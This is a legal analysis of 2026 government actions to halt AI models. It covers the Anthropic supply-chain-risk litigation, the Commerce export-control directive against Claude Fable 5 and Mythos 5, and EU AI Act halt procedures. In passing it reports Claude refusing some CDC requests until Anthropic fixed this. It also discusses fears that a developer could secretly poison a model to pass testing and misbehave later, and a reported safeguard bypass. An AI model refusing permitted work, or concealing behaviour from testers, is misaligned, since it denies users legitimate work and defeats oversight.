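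The case is relevant to halt orders because 10 U.S.C. 3252, the statute behind the designation, requires findings that a halt statute might also require. An official must find in writing that the measure is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made both findings, and Lin had to decide how much weight they deserved.

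### From a contract dispute to a designation

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

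On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from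 using Claude even for work unrelated to their contracts, such as a boot supplier's accounting.

On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. It sued on March 9. Lin blocked the two directives and the designation with a preliminary injunction on March 26. In August she granted summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

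### What the statute required

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage through their suppliers. It expected most of the targets to be hostile and foreign, so it left out the hearing that a contractor normally gets before the government excludes it. Congress required a series of written steps instead, and the department's regulations added a risk assessment.

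| What the law required | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials, including a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence | A recommendation by two senior officials, who wrote that they had consulted others; a risk assessment by Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| A written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk | The finding, with Michael's four-page memo as the only analysis behind it |
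| A written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The finding, in the words of the statute, with no discussion of any measure |
| Notice to committees of Congress, discussing the less intrusive measures considered and why they were not reasonably available | Six identical letters with no such discussion |

Hegseth had put the finding about less intrusive measures in writing, as the statute requires, but Lin called his statements boilerplate. Nobody had recorded which measures the department considered, and in a declaration submitted during the lawsuit, Michael asserted only that it had considered some. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without making the reasoned determination the statute requires. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had held in 2016 that an agency breaks the law when it gives a legal standard "mere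 lip service."

The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude under the ordinary procurement rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department argued in court that those rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned this gap in his memo, and Lin pointed to a regulation that already restricts subcontracts with excluded companies. The department may still have been right, since that regulation exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some versions of Claude might qualify. If the department had written a paragraph about the gap on March 3, the judge would have had a contemporaneous reason to assess.

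The department explained that Michael's office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025. But it had not amended its regulation, and it did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. The substitution mattered because the official who judged whether Anthropic could be trusted was also negotiating with it.

The department also argued that all of these errors were harmless. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a procedural error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. The department's lawyers had told the court that nobody could doubt Hegseth's commitment to his decision. Lin answered that he might still have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress's silence did not show what it would have done if Hegseth had briefed it properly. Accepting the department's argument would have perversely given stubborn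 officials less need to follow the procedure.

### The changing technical justification

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, but he did not explain how. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot see what military users type. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department approves it.

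The government's account then shifted. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he did not repeat this claim and wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the time of the final ruling, the department's lawyers said its true concern was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, rather than access to deployed models.

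This fear was not absurd, because a developer could in principle train a model to pass testing and misbehave later. But the government offered no evidence that its own testing would miss such tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the department's distrust was specific to Anthropic. The UK Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* on a similar point.

Some of the evidence for that distrust came too late to support the designation. In the lawsuit, Michael cited an internal memo in which Amodei had harshly criticized the department. The government's own index dated the article that made the memo public to March 4, the day after the designation, and nothing in the record suggested that officials had known of the memo earlier.

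### Timing and motive

Lin relied on the Supreme Court's ruling in the census case to conclude that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday. Michael's memo was dated the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that. Almost every supporting document dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit. The exception, a vendor's due-diligence report of February 26, contained no evidence of the supposed risks. No agency had documented a supply chain concern in several years of working with Anthropic.

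An official may start with a preference and still decide properly. The government cited *Biden v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a decision by officials who had favored the outcome from the start. Those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering the question, while Michael had prepared his assessment in one business day. Speed alone is weak evidence of pretext, because a real emergency might allow only one day, but the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

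On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The email was not in the official record, but Lin admitted it as evidence of bad faith, noting that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The email undercuts the government's later argument to the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude no matter what rights the contract gave the department. If officials believed that, signing a contract would not have removed the danger.

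Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an official action, the government must prove that it would have taken the action anyway. Michael's memo made Anthropic's case easier by listing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a national security threat. The memo was vague about the technology, so this was its most concrete reason, and the government was not allowed to act on it.

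### When a social media post counts as an order

A court can review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the action is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity met both conditions. He headed the department, wrote that the ban took effect immediately, and called the decision final. From that moment, any company dealing with both Anthropic and the military was in breach, and the department could quietly enforce the ban by denying those companies further contracts.

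The department's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban. They asked Lin to assume that, because Hegseth lacked the power to impose it, he could not have meant it. She refused, because under that reasoning courts could never review the orders that most clearly exceed an official's authority. She also cited a 2003 decision in which the D.C. Circuit treated an agency's press release as a binding rule.

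It was less clear whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was the decision itself or the start of a process that ended on March 3. Lin did not have to decide, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

The President was not a party to the case, so the judge dealt with his post by reviewing what agencies had done to carry it out. Nine agencies, including the Department of War, had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Five others, among them NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken steps to comply, but the record did not show that they had finished deciding. By the same test, a company could challenge a post by the head of a regulator ordering it to shut down a model at once, but could not yet challenge a post announcing that the regulator was considering a shutdown.

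### The missing hearing

Lin found that due process applied because the designation branded Anthropic an adversary and removed its right to compete for government work. The D.C. Circuit had found that due process applied for the same reason in *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier.

She then applied the *Mathews* balance, again relying heavily on *Hesai*. Anthropic knew that the department objected to its contract terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing. If officials had shown Anthropic the memo first, it could have told them that it had no access to deployed models. The department also had not shown any urgency. It controlled when new models went into use, so it had time to hear the company before accepting another one. Secrecy was no obstacle either, since the government later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

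The government pointed out that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within 30 days and go to court. Lin accepted that a later hearing can be enough in an emergency, or against a foreign adversary without constitutional rights. But Anthropic was a domestic company with substantial federal business, and nobody had shown an emergency.

### The government's case and the limits of deference

The government still had a serious argument. A military that depends on a supplier's software must predict how that supplier will behave in a crisis, and judges are badly placed to predict this. Anthropic had told the department that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025, a commercial version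 of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the required findings did not hold up.

Lin acknowledged that courts owe deference on national security but found the legal test unmet even with "maximum deference." Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering covert attacks, and judges do not defer on what a statute means. The department therefore had to connect Anthropic's conduct to a risk of covert attack. Its evidence was that the company had openly insisted on two contract terms and had asked a question about one operation. Deference allows an official to draw the more alarming of two reasonable conclusions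 from the evidence, but this evidence gave the department no articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

This standard could be too demanding in other settings. A supplier can pose a risk before it has sabotaged anything, so an official who waits for evidence of past sabotage may act too late. In this case, demanding evidence carried little risk because the department could stop using Claude at any time under its ordinary purchasing powers. A regulator worried about a dangerous model might have no such alternative, and a court might then reasonably accept weaker evidence for a short emergency halt.

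### What the relief order did

In a separate order, Lin vacated the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and the nine agencies' orders, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She also permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the directives. The department could still reject Anthropic's products or switch to another supplier by lawful means. She refused the government's request for a seven-day stay because the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

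In April, the government had appealed the preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled in a related case. The final judgment probably made that appeal moot. To challenge the judgment, the government had to file a new appeal within 60 days, by October 26.

### The parallel case in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company challenging an exclusion under that statute must file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to litigate the same events in two courts.

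Hegseth made similar findings under this statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he found a significant supply chain risk, a need to remove Claude, and no less intrusive measure reasonably available. He also found an urgent national security interest, which allowed him to act before giving Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the statute normally provides.

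The D.C. Circuit denied a stay on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. In denying the stay, it compared the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May 19 argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude remained unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

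Reconsideration was slow. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the court on June 4, three months after the original notice, that it had received the department's decision. The department evidently kept the exclusion in place. On June 24, the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble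 intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion, citing Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute over the military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage." The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered Anthropic's control over training and possible updates sufficient without that claim.

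Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the statute to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk a national security designation.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Lin needed evidence of an adversary's sabotage, and the department had none. The D.C. Circuit needed evidence that Anthropic could change what Claude does, as any company that trains a model can. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Under its reading, the government did not have to prove that Anthropic might betray the military, which was the weakest part of its case. That reading also makes the statute very broad, because every major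 developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The definition alone therefore does little to separate a risky supplier from an ordinary one.

The wording of the statutes does not fully explain the different outcomes. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Hegseth stated that finding in those terms under both. Lin gave it no weight because nothing in the record supported it, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the department's reasons in the Washington case also came largely from an under secretary's memo. The courts' different treatment of a bare finding on alternatives suggests that a court's view of its own role in military decisions can matter as much as the quality of the findings.

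The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. This may be partly because the D.C. Circuit had to review only Anthropic's removal from the department's own systems and contract work. A contract dispute is a plausible reason for that removal, though a poor explanation for a government-wide ban and a boycott reaching private business.

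The sharpest conflict is over the missing hearing. The majority held that Anthropic had received due process because the department promptly told it about the exclusion and the reasons and let it contest them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a petition in which Anthropic quotes the majority as finding the procedural shortfalls harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the same court had refused to assume that a company's reply would have made no difference. The cases may differ because, by the time of the June reconsideration, the department had considered Anthropic's objections and kept its decision. But Hegseth had publicly declared his decision final before anyone wrote the risk memo, so his refusal to reverse it three months later is weak evidence of what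 a hearing in February would have achieved.

In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

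## Government directives whose reasons are not disclosed

In the supply-chain cases, both courts could read a memo setting out the government's reasons. When the Commerce Department forced two Claude models off the market in June 2026, its letter gave no factual reason, and the law the department used removes most of the court review that would normally make an agency supply one. The government can also get a halt by asking for it, which leaves no order to challenge.

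### The order and the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times (2026), citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic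 employees.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

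Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that later sued, put the deadline at about 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic said only that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. If officials knew this would happen, they forced a worldwide withdrawal without having to justify one. Otherwise, they would have learned it by calling the company.

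### Two accounts of the danger

The government did not publish the letter, though Bloomberg did on June 16. Lutnick cited legal provisions but did not say what danger he had found. Anthropic had to work out the reason from what officials told it orally. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and harmless, and that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. It argued that if one such gap justified a recall, almost no developer could release a new model. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

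*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both the company's account and a different one from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, the company had some warning. But as in *Ralls*, contact with officials would not amount to a hearing if the company had not seen their evidence.

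Anthropic published test results on June 30 showing that every other model it tried, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the report could repeat the test. If the result holds, officials needed a reason for restricting this model and not its competitors. The UK Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* because it could not justify a similar distinction. Officials may have had a reason here, such as a difference in how easily attackers could use the bypass on each model.

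Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth did not issue the order, so his celebration is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives. Because the government did not state its reasons, outsiders could not confirm or rule out the suspicion.

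### The staged return

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed the organizations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but did not say what this involved. The government has not published the list or explained how it chose the organizations.

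On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. 9to5Mac reports that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

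The published terms do not show whether the filter or the wider promises ended the halt. Most of the promises concerned Anthropic's future conduct, not the flaw that had apparently triggered the order. If Lutnick had stated a condition for lifting the halt on June 12, the company could have worked toward it from the first day. He wrote only that the license requirement applied "until further notice," which left the department free to ask for almost anything while the models were offline, though nobody has shown that it made improper demands.

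### What a court could still examine

In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted export control decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the requirements for public notice and hearings, the duty in section 555(e) to explain a refusal, and the entire chapter on judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a court to set the directive aside as arbitrary, which is how the challengers won in *State Farm* and the census case.

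Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar such claims unless Congress clearly says so. The company could have argued that the order punished it for its speech, or that the department owed it notice and a chance to answer the evidence. To defeat the second argument, the government would probably have had to explain why the order could not wait even a day. A constitutional claim can therefore force officials to give a judge some of the reasons they left out of the order.

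A company can also argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. The department treats the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to apply this rule to someone who only uses a model. The user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export controls.

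The department could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds that the same rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members doubted that existing law covered it.

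*Loper Bright* has judges choose the better reading of a law, but it interpreted the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that export law sets aside. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that Commerce had plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and the company lost. Under this test, Commerce could win even if it was wrong about what counts as an export, as long as its reading was arguable.

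Anthropic might have had a better argument about the provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulation covers military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the same section requires the government to identify those technologies through an interagency process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review. He said none was required, but a judge might have disagreed.

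The remaining option is to go back to the department. Its regulations give a company 45 days to appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. In this case Kessler would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior. Anthropic could also have applied for a license. Before refusing one, the department must give its reasons as far as national security allows, and the applicant gets 20 days to respond. Licensing decisions can take up to 90 days, more than four times as long as the halt lasted.

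### Whether a customer can sue

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the directive exceeded the export-control statutes and asked the court to vacate it. Legion said the shutdown was doing "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

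A federal court can hear a case only if the defendant's action caused the plaintiff a concrete injury that a ruling could repair. Legion could probably have met this test, although the government could have argued that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, chose to cut off American customers. That choice was a predictable result of an order that took effect before the company could check anyone's nationality. The Supreme Court accepted a similar indirect injury in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), when it let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because the rules reduced demand for fuel. A ruling could also have repaired Legion's injury, since Anthropic clearly wanted to restore access and would have done so if the court had vacated the order.

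The court never ruled, because Legion dropped its claims days after the government rescinded the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Other short halts may escape review for the same reason. Courts can still hear disputes that end too quickly to litigate, but the plaintiff must usually show a reasonable expectation that it will face the same action again. Anthropic, which keeps releasing new models, would find that easier to show than one of its customers would.

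### Halts by request

According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government asked OpenAI in late June to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners it had vetted. OpenAI agreed, which delayed the wider release. There was no public order (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, on June 2. It told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models before release. Selected "trusted partners" would then get access ahead of the public. According to a summary on Mondaq, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but companies may feel they have to take part.

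The disclaimer applies only to what this executive order authorizes and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a license requirement on two models. Any developer that receives a nonbinding request now knows that the government might respond to a refusal with a similar requirement.

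*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the leading case on when such pressure becomes unlawful. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress someone's speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone and legal power, whether the recipient took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

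Some of these factors favor a company in OpenAI's position. The government had shown it was willing to use its power by using it on a competitor, and OpenAI did what the government asked. But the wording of the request is not public, and nobody has shown that an official threatened anything. *Vullo* also protects speech, and officials who want to delay a model because it is good at hacking are not obviously suppressing an opinion. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers what a model produces. A claim would be much stronger if officials had complained about the company's public statements.

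Customers would find it even harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social-media users who said officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The users could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals they complained of. OpenAI's customers would have to prove that the company would have released GPT-5.6 sooner without the request, and OpenAI and the government would hold most of the evidence.

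### The suit for the release-review rules

If a company could see the government's rules, it might at least compare a request with them. The White House said in early August that the voluntary framework was complete, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. One official told reporters that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

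Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants, legal basis and criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests that determine which models count as dangerous. It argues that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and that companies cannot find out why the government excluded them.

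On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, which the government says it derived from confidential customer lists. The last is a draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the program's legal authority.

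The refusal to release the framework is the hardest to defend. The government now says that disclosure could gravely damage national security, although an official described the document as unclassified in August. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, so both statements could be true, but the change needs an explanation. The government also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations, which generally does not cover a final policy that an agency applies to others. The judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether at least some can be released. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds.

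### Arguments for and against secrecy

Officials sometimes need to act before they can write a document that is safe to publish. A detailed account of a safeguard bypass could help attackers use it, and an intelligence report could expose its source. Publishing the tests that trigger government review could let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Quiet requests also have an advantage for companies, because if the government calls a model dangerous in a public order, that can frighten customers even if it withdraws the order a week later.

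These arguments justify withholding particular facts, usually for a limited time. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who can order a halt, which test applies or how a company can get the halt lifted. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, made this distinction about the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes him as saying that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the program works.

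Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Whether the June bypass gave attackers anything new depended partly on what other companies' models could do. If the government had shared its evidence with some outside researchers, they could have helped answer this within days. Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, published with an independent analysis about six weeks after the incident. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI was explaining a past attack and the government might have been trying to prevent one. But by December the government had had more than five months to publish an account of the June order, and Anthropic had long since blocked the bypass.

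The other danger is that officials will use a security claim to hide a political motive. On October 13, 2026, federal judge Timothy Kelly ruled against the President's ban on more than 70 journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. The government had invoked national security, but Kelly relied on the President's own public remarks to conclude that the ban was meant to change the outlets' reporting, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the government has said it will appeal. It shows that judges can test a security claim when an official talks openly about other motives, but they have much less evidence when the official gives no reasons and says nothing in public.

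A government can protect sensitive details by publishing its findings in more general terms. After the June halt, Anthropic proposed that the industry rate each bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The Commerce Department could have published ratings like these without describing the bypass. However, because the first criterion compares a bypass with existing tools, a bypass of any one model would score low on it if every leading model could help with the same serious attack, however dangerous the models were together. A regulator would therefore also need to record the absolute level of danger.

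### Letting someone else read the reasons

When officials cannot publish all their reasons, a judge can read the rest in private. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' certificates on security grounds after reading classified evidence that the pilots had not seen. Private review stops an official from citing secret evidence that does not exist. It is less likely to reveal a mistake, because the judge hears only the government's explanation. A judge who read only the Amazon report would have seen that Fable 5 could produce something worrying, but would not have heard Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce it too.

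Judges also know that secret evidence is risky. In 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, it did not rely on the classified evidence the government had filed. The same approach would be useful for halt orders, because the government would have to make as much of its case as possible in public and use secret evidence only for what it could not prove otherwise.

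Security-cleared lawyers can partly make up for a developer's inability to challenge evidence it cannot see. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have read classified evidence on condition that they do not share it with their clients. Britain uses special advocates, who represent a person's interests in closed hearings but generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the secret material. This restriction would seriously hamper a lawyer in an AI case, who would need an engineer to explain whether a test result was meaningful. The court should therefore also clear a technical expert, preferably one from the developer, since outsiders may not know how its safeguards work.

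The executive also controls who gets a clearance, so it could delay a case, or influence who argues it, by processing clearances slowly. In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances at law firms he regarded as opponents, and federal district judges struck down several of those orders. A statute on AI halts could reduce the problem by having the court choose from a standing list of lawyers and experts who already have clearances.

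Reports to legislators can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, such as the government halting one company's models while only sending requests to another. Congressional committees can also receive classified material and question officials directly. But a committee cannot put a model back online, and members of the President's party may not want to embarrass the administration. Reports can also be as uninformative as public findings, as the Department of War's letters to Congress about Anthropic were. Live questioning was more productive in the export-control case, where Kessler disclosed the lack of interagency review at a House hearing. By then, both models had been back online for about two weeks.

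## Halts ordered by regulators or sought from courts

Export-control law exempted the Commerce Department from most of the usual procedure in June 2026. Ordinary regulators have less freedom, and legislatures constrain them in two main ways. Under an order-first design, the regulator issues the halt order itself and the company can challenge it in court afterwards, so the system is off during the dispute. Under a court-first design, the regulator must persuade a judge to halt the system, which keeps running in the meantime.

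### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets regulators order a halt without first going to court. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national market-surveillance authority (the kind of body that also polices unsafe toys and machinery) must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the act, the authority must give the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. Perez notes that "recall" in the act includes disabling a system that customers already use.

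Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products, sets the procedure. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, send the measure to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip this step only if health, safety or another public interest that the law protects makes the matter too urgent. It must then hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review its own measure.

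The ordinary route is slow because the company gets 10 working days to reply and 15 to take corrective action, which adds five weeks to the time the evaluation takes. The urgent route can be immediate, but Article 18 sets no deadline for the later hearing or review, and the authority reviews its own decision. A company that wants an independent review has to go to a national court.

A ban in one country then goes through the Union safeguard procedure. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, describe the breach and the risk, and include the company's arguments. If neither the Commission nor any authority objects within three months (30 days for prohibited practices), the act treats the ban as justified. If one does, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and decide within six months of the notification (60 days for prohibited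 practices). If the Commission approves the ban, every member state must restrict the system, and if not, the first country must withdraw the ban.

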